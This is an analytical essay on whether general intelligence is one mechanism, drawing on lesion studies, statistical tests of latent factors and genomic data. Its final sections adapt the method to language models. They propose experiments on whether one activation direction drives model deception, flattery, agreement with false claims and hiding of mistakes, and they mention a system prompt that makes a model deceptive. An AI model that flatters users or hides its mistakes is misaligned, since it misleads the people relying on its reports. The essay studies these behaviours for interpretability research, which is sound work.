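They also exclude investment models, in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge. The argument against mutualism is that lowering the limit of one ability eventually lowers the others, so no deficit could stay confined to one ability. But this argument describes the levels that abilities reach when growth ends. If abilities stop supporting each other in adulthood, a stroke at 60 could lower one without affecting the others.

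A defender of sampling can reply that a lesion's effects depend on where the elements are. If Thomson's bonds were scattered at random through the brain, a lesion that destroyed 5 percent of them would remove about 5 percent of the bonds used by every test, and all deficits would be general. Local deficits therefore count against random scattering, but Thomson's model doesn't specify where the bonds are. In the earlier example of process overlap, destroying 20 of the 50 verbal processes would remove an average of 16 of the 100 processes used by a verbal test and none of those used by a spatial test. Destroying 20 of the 100 executive processes would remove about 12 from every test. Under process overlap, some injuries would therefore cause local deficits and others general ones.

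Models with g easily pass Protzko and Colom's test because they also contain narrower abilities that an injury can damage individually. Local deficits are evidence for those narrower abilities but don't directly support g. Direct support would come from injuries that impair every ability.

Some injuries do have broad effects. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues found that, in 80 patients with focal cortical lesions, damage to particular frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, the broad ability closest to g, while damage elsewhere did not. Bowren, Adolphs and colleagues studied g itself in 402 patients with long-standing lesions (*Multivariate Lesion-Behavior Mapping of General Cognitive Ability and Its Psychometric Constituents*, 2020). The damage most closely linked to low g was in the white matter beneath the left temporo-parietal junction, where several bundles of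 nerve fibres converge. In these patients, g was also statistically indistinguishable from working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind.

Bowren and colleagues then used their map to predict g in 101 other patients who had recently had a stroke. The predictions correlated with measured g at 0.42, so they explained about 18 percent of the variance. Because the map came from different people, this is good evidence that the location matters, though most of the variation in g remained unexplained.

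Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, enlarged the original sample to 473 patients and asked how g affects maps of narrower abilities. They fitted two models to 23 tests. One allowed the abilities to correlate, so each still included the contribution of g. The other, a bifactor model, separated g from the narrower abilities. The researchers then mapped each ability to the lesions that impaired it, and the maps were less alike when g had been separated out. This held for the location of the damage and for two estimates of the brain connections it had disrupted. Part of the change is expected, because the bifactor model forces the narrower abilities to be uncorrelated. Controlling for age or lesion size did not have the same effect.

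Two of their patients had low visuospatial ability (used in tasks such as copying figures and judging the angles of lines) in the model without a separate g. The first had average g and a lesion in a right-hemisphere area linked to visuospatial ability. The second had a lesion in a left-hemisphere area linked to g and, in the bifactor model, had low g but normal visuospatial ability. The low visuospatial score thus came from a local deficit in the first patient and a general one in the second, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that focal damage has only local effects.

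It is less clear that the second kind of injury damages a single capacity. Mental tests usually depend on language, which relies mostly on the left hemisphere, so a language deficit could look like low g. Sozer and colleagues used about as many visual tests as verbal ones and found partly separate areas for language and g, but they leave the question open. Lesion size could also produce a general factor, since large injuries tend to impair many abilities, but the researchers adjusted for it when they drew the maps.

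The location also suggests another possible explanation, because a small injury where many nerve fibres converge can disconnect many otherwise unrelated systems. Center for BrainHealth's *Focal brain lesions cause widespread disruption of the modular organization* describes a study of 35 patients with focal lesions and 24 healthy people. Damage to regions that connect different brain networks seemed to disrupt communication across the whole brain, while the effects were more local when the damaged regions connected areas within one network.

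We would therefore expect damage to such a junction to cause general deficits whether g is one capacity, perhaps working memory, or an aggregate whose parts send their signals through the same place. Partial injuries to the junction could help distinguish the two. If g is one capacity, an injury anywhere in the junction should lower all the test scores in roughly fixed proportions, but if g is an aggregate, injuries to different fibres should impair different mixtures of tests.

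## Testing whether separate causes act through one variable

If several causes, such as drugs, genes, schooling or brain injuries, affect a set of test scores through one variable, each of them has to change the scores in the same proportions. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2020) turns this requirement into a test that can reject a proposed common cause even though it can't be observed directly.

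### Dividing each effect by the loading

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt distinguish two models that psychologists often treat as one. The basic factor model is Spearman's equation, xᵢ = wᵢg + eᵢ, which describes how the scores vary together. The structural model adds the assumption that every outside variable relates to the scores only through g. A good fit to the correlations supports the basic model but provides no evidence for this added assumption.

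Take a treatment as the outside variable. In the structural model, people with the same g have the same expected scores whether or not they received it. The average score of treated people on test i is therefore

E(xᵢ | treated) = wᵢ E(g | treated) + E(eᵢ)

and the equation for untreated people has the same last term. Subtracting the two equations gives

Δᵢ = wᵢ Δg

where Δᵢ is the difference between the groups on test i and Δg is the difference in their average g. Researchers can't measure Δg, but it is the same number for every test. So Δᵢ/wᵢ must be the same for every test too.

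| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Effect of treatment A | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Effect of A divided by loading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect of treatment B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of B divided by loading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Treatment A has the effects we would expect if it raised g by half a standard deviation. Treatment B can't work only through g, because raising g enough to produce the gains on tests 1 and 2 would also have raised scores on tests 3 and 4.

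Correlations alone would hardly reveal the problem with treatment B. If 500 out of 1,000 people received it, the correlation between tests 1 and 2 would rise from 0.72 to 0.73, a rise smaller than the sampling error of 0.015. But the error in each measured treatment effect would be about 0.06, so a researcher could easily tell an effect of 0.45 from zero.

The outside variable can also be something that happens after the tests, such as death. If g affects survival and the scores themselves do not, the earlier scores of people who died and people who survived must differ in proportion to the loadings. The relation between g and survival doesn't have to be causal. If poverty lowers g and separately raises mortality, the differences are still proportional, because poverty affects the scores only through g. Researchers therefore don't have to adjust for such confounders before running the test.

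One version of the test uses estimated loadings, which requires at least three measured variables with uncorrelated e terms. If the e terms are correlated, the loadings may be wrong and the test may reject a true common cause. The other version avoids estimating loadings by comparing at least three groups. Under the structural model, the difference between group k and a reference group on test i must equal βₖαᵢ, where βₖ depends only on the group and αᵢ only on the test. The table of these differences therefore has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of one another. With several factors, the rank can be as high as the number of factors.

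### Life satisfaction and mortality

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied both versions to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire whose five statements people rate from 1 to 7. A single factor fits the answers well. In an earlier study of 12,998 people by Kim and colleagues, the third of participants with the highest total scores were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as the third with the lowest, after adjustment for health, income and many other characteristics. The ratios for the individual statements varied.

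| Statement | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | 0.75 | 0.61–0.91 |
| "The conditions of my life are excellent" | 0.79 | 0.66–0.95 |
| "I am satisfied with my life" | 0.72 | 0.62–0.84 |
| "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life" | 0.85 | 0.73–0.99 |
| "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" | 0.98 | 0.83–1.16 |

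Agreement with the last statement had almost no relation to survival. But the intervals for the last two statements overlap, and a statement with a low loading should have a weaker relation anyway, so the ratios alone aren't enough to judge the structural model. The test that uses loadings accounts for both points. With 12,135 people, its statistic was 57.25. If the structural model were true, the statistic would average about 4, and a value this large would occur in about one in 90 billion samples.

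For the version without loadings, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt divided 10,362 people into four groups by survival and whether they had exercised at least once a week. The statistic was 141.73, against an expected value of 8. They conclude that the scale does not measure a single "life satisfaction" variable that accounts for its relation to mortality.

They don't recommend abandoning the scale, which may still summarize several aspects of satisfaction well. The rejection also doesn't identify the right model, since the circumstances behind each answer might affect health separately, or there might be two or more underlying variables. Without the last statement, the other four might pass the test for mortality but still fail it for another outcome. Passing with many treatments and outcomes would be evidence for a single variable, but not proof.

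### Genetic variants that bypass g

Geneticists can run the same test with thousands of causes, because each place where people's DNA differs is a possible cause of differences in their scores. Grotzinger, Rhemtulla and colleagues (2019) introduced a statistic for this, called Q_SNP, in *Genomic structural equation modelling provides insights into the multivariate genetic architecture* (an SNP is a difference in a single letter of DNA). It compares a model in which an SNP affects several traits only through their common factor with a model in which it affects each trait separately. A large Q_SNP means that the SNP's effects are not proportional to the traits' loadings on that factor.

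Grotzinger and colleagues applied this test to twelve questionnaire items about neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions. With one common factor, 69 variants failed the test. Of these, 28 still failed when the model had two factors, and 20 when it had three. We would expect this if some of the variants act on narrower tendencies that a single factor merges.

De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021) studied intelligence in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, using seven tests from UK Biobank, a large health study of British adults. Their genetic g, a common factor of the genetic contributions to the tests, explained 58 percent of the genetic variance on average, ranging from 9 percent for reaction time to 95 percent for a task of connecting numbers and letters in alternating order.

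Thirty regions of the genome were associated with genetic g, 24 failed the Q test, and three did both. One of the three, on chromosome 17, was most strongly associated with reaction time and probably affects speed more than general ability. A variant in APOE, a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, also failed the Q test. Its associations with the cognitive tests followed their loadings on genetic g, except that it had almost no association with the verbal and numerical reasoning test. Scores on that test differ little with age in this sample, so the variant may affect cognitive ageing rather than g.

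The Q test has limited power, so a region that doesn't fail it may still not act through g. The study used the same p-value threshold, 5 in 100 million, for association with g and for failing the Q test. With seven cognitive tests, that threshold corresponds to a chi-square statistic of about 30 for association but about 45 for failure, so a region that scored 35 on both would count as acting through g. Sample sizes also varied widely, from 11,263 people for a puzzle about moving hoops between pegs to 331,679 for a memory test. Estimated effects on the puzzle are therefore roughly five times less precise, and the Q test could easily miss that a variant has no effect on it.

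Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even trivial departures from proportionality become statistically significant. De la Fuente, Londoño-Correa and Tucker-Drob (2025), in *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors*, therefore also measure the size of the departure. They calculate the root mean square difference between each test's actual genetic correlation with an outside trait and the correlation that the common factor predicts. By default, they treat the departure as meaningful only if this value exceeds both 0.10 and a quarter of the typical correlation.

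Of the 20 outside traits examined, 15 had a significant genetic correlation with g. Thirteen of those 15 failed the significance test, but only five also failed the size criterion. The results table lists these five as educational attainment, general cognitive performance, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, social deprivation and parents' lifespan, while the text lists loneliness in place of social deprivation. Schizophrenia, which had a genetic correlation of −0.39 with g, was one of the two traits that passed both criteria.

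A model that forces every association through a common factor can exaggerate the factor's importance. For example, educational attainment had a genetic correlation of 0.44 with g when the model connected it to the cognitive tests only through g. The correlation fell to 0.29 when the researchers also let educational attainment relate directly to matrix puzzles and to verbal and numerical reasoning.

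A faulty measurement can also cause a failure. The same paper combined three measures of genetic risk for Alzheimer's disease, one based on diagnosed patients and the others on people's reports about their mothers and about their fathers. Genes associated with more education were linked to lower risk in the measure based on patients but to higher risk in the one based on reports about mothers. The researchers suspect biased reporting or a biased sample rather than a second form of the disease. In a network, a badly scored behaviour could cause a similar failure, so a researcher should check the outlying measure before inferring a second mechanism.

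### Broad and narrow causes

Proportional effects are evidence for a common factor only if the bonds model would have predicted something else. Suppose a cause raises every one of Thomson's N bonds by δ. Test i uses Npᵢ bonds, so its score rises by Npᵢδ. Its standard deviation is √(Npᵢ), so in standard deviations the rise is

Npᵢδ/√(Npᵢ) = δ√N × √pᵢ

which is proportional to the test's loading, √pᵢ. If a cause raises only one bond by δ, the tests that use this bond rise by δ/√(Npᵢ), and the others do not change. The table gives the results for 100 bonds and four tests with the usual loadings.

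| Cause | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bond rises by 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Divided by loading | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One bond, used by tests 1 and 2, rises by 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Divided by loading | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| One bond, used by all four tests, rises by 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Divided by loading | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

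The first row matches the effects of treatment A exactly, although this model has no general factor. A good school or a healthy diet might work this way, so showing that either raises all scores in proportion would not distinguish Spearman's theory from Thomson's. A change to one bond does distinguish them. Even if all four tests use that bond, the effects are not proportional, because the largest is on the test with the lowest loading.

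A cause can look general even if it affects only some of the bonds. If a gene raises 100 bonds chosen at random from 10,000, its expected effects on the tests are proportional to their loadings. Its actual effects would typically deviate from proportionality by about 5 percent for test 1 and 13 percent for test 4.

This weakens an argument that Grotzinger, de la Fuente and colleagues (2022) made against Thomson in *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways*. They tested whether predicted gene activity in brain tissue relates to the seven UK Biobank tests only through genetic g. The results were consistent with g for 76 genes and inconsistent for 62. In simulations, their statistical test detected every gene whose effects departed strongly from the factor's pattern, but it had less power to detect smaller departures.

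Grotzinger and colleagues argue that genes acting on all seven tests contradict the bonds model, which allows tests to correlate even when no process is common to all of them. But the model allows one gene to influence many bonds. For a gene that barely reaches their significance threshold, the estimated effect on g has a relative error of about 20 percent, too large to detect deviations of 5 to 13 percent. The 76 genes are therefore compatible with either model. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote more cautiously in 2021 that their discoveries were not enough to determine what causes the positive correlations.

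Many genetic effects are narrower than g. Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025), in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, combined the seven tests with five tests of reading and language, and found that g explained an average of 47 percent of the tests' genetic variance. Removing g reduced the average genetic correlation between tests from 0.45 to −0.07. Holding the sum of all the bonds fixed would also remove the correlations in Thomson's model, so this result doesn't favour Spearman's.

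A single failure does not refute a common factor either, since Spearman allowed each test to have its own causes. The models differ in the full set of effects they predict for narrow causes.

| Model | Cause that raises everything equally | Narrow cause |
|---|---|---|
| Common factor | all tests rise in proportion | all tests rise in proportion if it acts on g, and only one test rises if it acts on that test's specific ability |
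| Bonds | all tests rise in proportion | only the tests that use the bond rise |
| Mutualism, with equal interactions | all tests rise in proportion | all tests eventually rise, but the ability it acts on rises most |

One could still define g as the sum of all the causes that raise scores on every test in the same proportions. This g would meet the proportionality criterion by definition, but it would be a single mechanism only if those causes acted on the tests through one variable. If narrow causes of very different kinds all produced the same proportions, that would be good evidence that they share such a variable, because separate routes would match only by coincidence.

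A system prompt that instructs a language model to be deceptive is probably a broad cause, since it may change tone, factual accuracy and willingness to help together. Steering along a dominant component is also broad if that component sums many features. Either intervention could change several behaviours in fixed proportions even if the model has no single deception variable.

Joshi and colleagues make a related point about sparse shift autoencoders, which learn concepts from pairs of inputs that differ in some of those concepts. If every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, the method can't recover the two concepts separately. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which can't be told apart by looking or weighing but can be with a magnet. To distinguish one variable from several, an experiment has to include a cause that could affect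 one of the several variables without the others.

### The effect matrix of a network

Several network studies have done parts of such an experiment. Zhao and colleagues and *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* each intervened on two directions separately and compared the effects, and Delisle and Tan held the projection on PC1 at its average. The following procedure is a proposal that combines such steps with VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test:

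1. Find the candidate direction v using one set of prompts, and run the remaining steps on another set.
2. Choose several narrow causes that act before the layer where v was found. These could be small edits to a prompt, such as adding that the user is upset, or changes to single SAE features in an earlier layer.
3. Choose several outcomes and score them separately, for example how often the model flatters, agrees with a false claim or hides a mistake.
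4. Apply each cause alone and record how much every outcome changes from the unedited prompt. The result is a matrix with a row for each cause and a column for each outcome.
5. Test whether the matrix has rank one, allowing for sampling error.
6. Repeat the experiment while holding the projection on v at its value for the unedited prompt, and see whether the causes still affect the outcomes.

The earlier example with four perpendicular variables illustrates steps 4 to 6, with y = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ for flattery and z = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄ for hiding mistakes. If every pair of variables has the same positive correlation across prompts and all have equal variance, PC1 is their equal sum, v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Holding the projection at a value c means changing the activation h to

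h + (c − hᵀv)v

which leaves everything at right angles to v as it was.

| Cause | Change in y | Change in z | Change in y, projection held | Change in z, projection held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x₁ by 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Raise x₂ by 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Raise x₃ by 2 | 2 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| Raise all four by 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

For two causes and two outcomes, the matrix has rank one if the products of its diagonally opposite entries are equal. This is the tetrad check with causes in place of two of the tests. For x₁ and x₃, the products are 4 × 4 = 16 and 2 × 2 = 4, so no single variable can carry the effects of both causes. For x₁ and x₂, both products are 4, so a researcher who had tried only these two causes would have found rank one. The causes should therefore be as different from each other as possible.

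Holding the projection fixed leads to the same conclusion. Raising x₁ by 2 raises the projection by 1, and subtracting that increase lowers all four variables by 0.5. If one variable carried the whole effect, holding it fixed would leave no effect on either behaviour. Instead, the effect on flattery falls from 4 to 1, and the effect on hiding mistakes changes from 2 to −1. Mediation could look nearly complete if only flattery were measured. The last row of the table shows that a broad cause's effects disappear completely when the projection is held fixed, even though the network has no single variable behind the two behaviours.

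Even if one variable carries all the effects, some effect might remain because the estimated direction v is slightly wrong. If v has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction that the later layers use, holding the projection on v fixed removes 0.9², or 81 percent, of every effect and leaves 19 percent. The remaining effects still form a matrix of rank one. Unlike in the example with four variables, they don't change sign for one cause and keep it for another, so their pattern can distinguish a misaligned direction from a second variable.

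The leading component can explain most of a matrix whose rank is greater than one. For the three narrow causes in the table, the best rank-one approximation accounts for 90 percent of the summed squares, although two different patterns are present. To judge the rank, a researcher should compare the remaining 10 percent with sampling error, and report its size as well as its significance.

This comparison may need many prompts. Suppose that raising x₁ adds 20 percentage points to the rate of flattery and 10 to the rate of hiding mistakes, while raising x₃ adds 10 and 20. The difference between the two patterns is (20 − 10) − (10 − 20), or 20 points. If all the rates are near 50 percent and the measurements are independent, 100 prompts per measurement give a standard error of 10 points, and 400 prompts give 5.

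### How the procedure can mislead

The procedure uses behaviours as outcomes because neurons feed directly into later layers, whereas an answer on a questionnaire normally has no effect of its own. PC1 also doesn't cause the activity of the neurons in its layer, because it is a weighted sum of that activity.

The proportionality test would also be far too strict if applied to neurons. A neuron's loading on PC1 is proportional to its entry in v, so equal ratios would require the cause to shift the activation exactly parallel to v. Almost any edit to a prompt would fail this test, because it also changes how the network represents the words. Readouts of specific concepts from later layers would be better indicators than neurons, though a readout trained on biased examples could fail for the same reason as the reports about mothers.

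Later layers may compensate for the intervention by recomputing a variable after the researcher has fixed it. If the projection is fixed only at the last token, for example, attention heads in later layers can still get the missing information from earlier tokens. The causes would then continue to affect every outcome, and a real mediator would look irrelevant. Measuring the same variable in later layers would show whether it had returned. Fixing the projection at every token may prevent the recomputation, but it interferes more with the rest of the model's computation.

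Two causes that act through one variable can have effects that aren't proportional, because behaviours may respond to that variable nonlinearly. Suppose one variable controls both flattery, which normally occurs in 50 percent of answers, and hiding mistakes, which normally occurs in 5 percent. One cause raises the log-odds of both behaviours by 1, and another raises them by 2. The weaker cause then increases flattery by 23 percentage points and hiding mistakes by 8, while the stronger one increases them by 38 and 23. Measuring the effects in log-odds would make them proportional in this example, but real responses may follow some other curve.

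Researchers can test whether two causes act through one variable without knowing the curve that relates that variable to flattery. They adjust the strength of the causes until both raise flattery by the same amount on each prompt. If both act only through that variable, and flattery always increases with it, they must then also have equal effects on every other outcome. The test works best at moderate strengths, because when both causes push a behaviour close to 100 percent, they will seem to match even if they act through different variables.

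Holding a projection fixed while a prompt changes the rest of the activation can produce a combination that never occurs in normal use, and later layers may respond to it unpredictably. Researchers can reduce this risk by using only projection values that occur on ordinary prompts. They can also check for it by repeating the experiment with a random direction along which the activation moves equally far. If holding the projection onto that direction fixed disturbs the outcomes just as much, the experiment provides little evidence about mediation.

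A researcher can also look for natural prompts in which a cause is present but the projection equals its value without the cause. If the mechanism is unitary, the outcomes should also match those without the cause. This method avoids artificial activations but gives the researcher less control, because something else in those prompts must have offset the cause's effect on the projection, and that other factor may affect the outcomes by another route.
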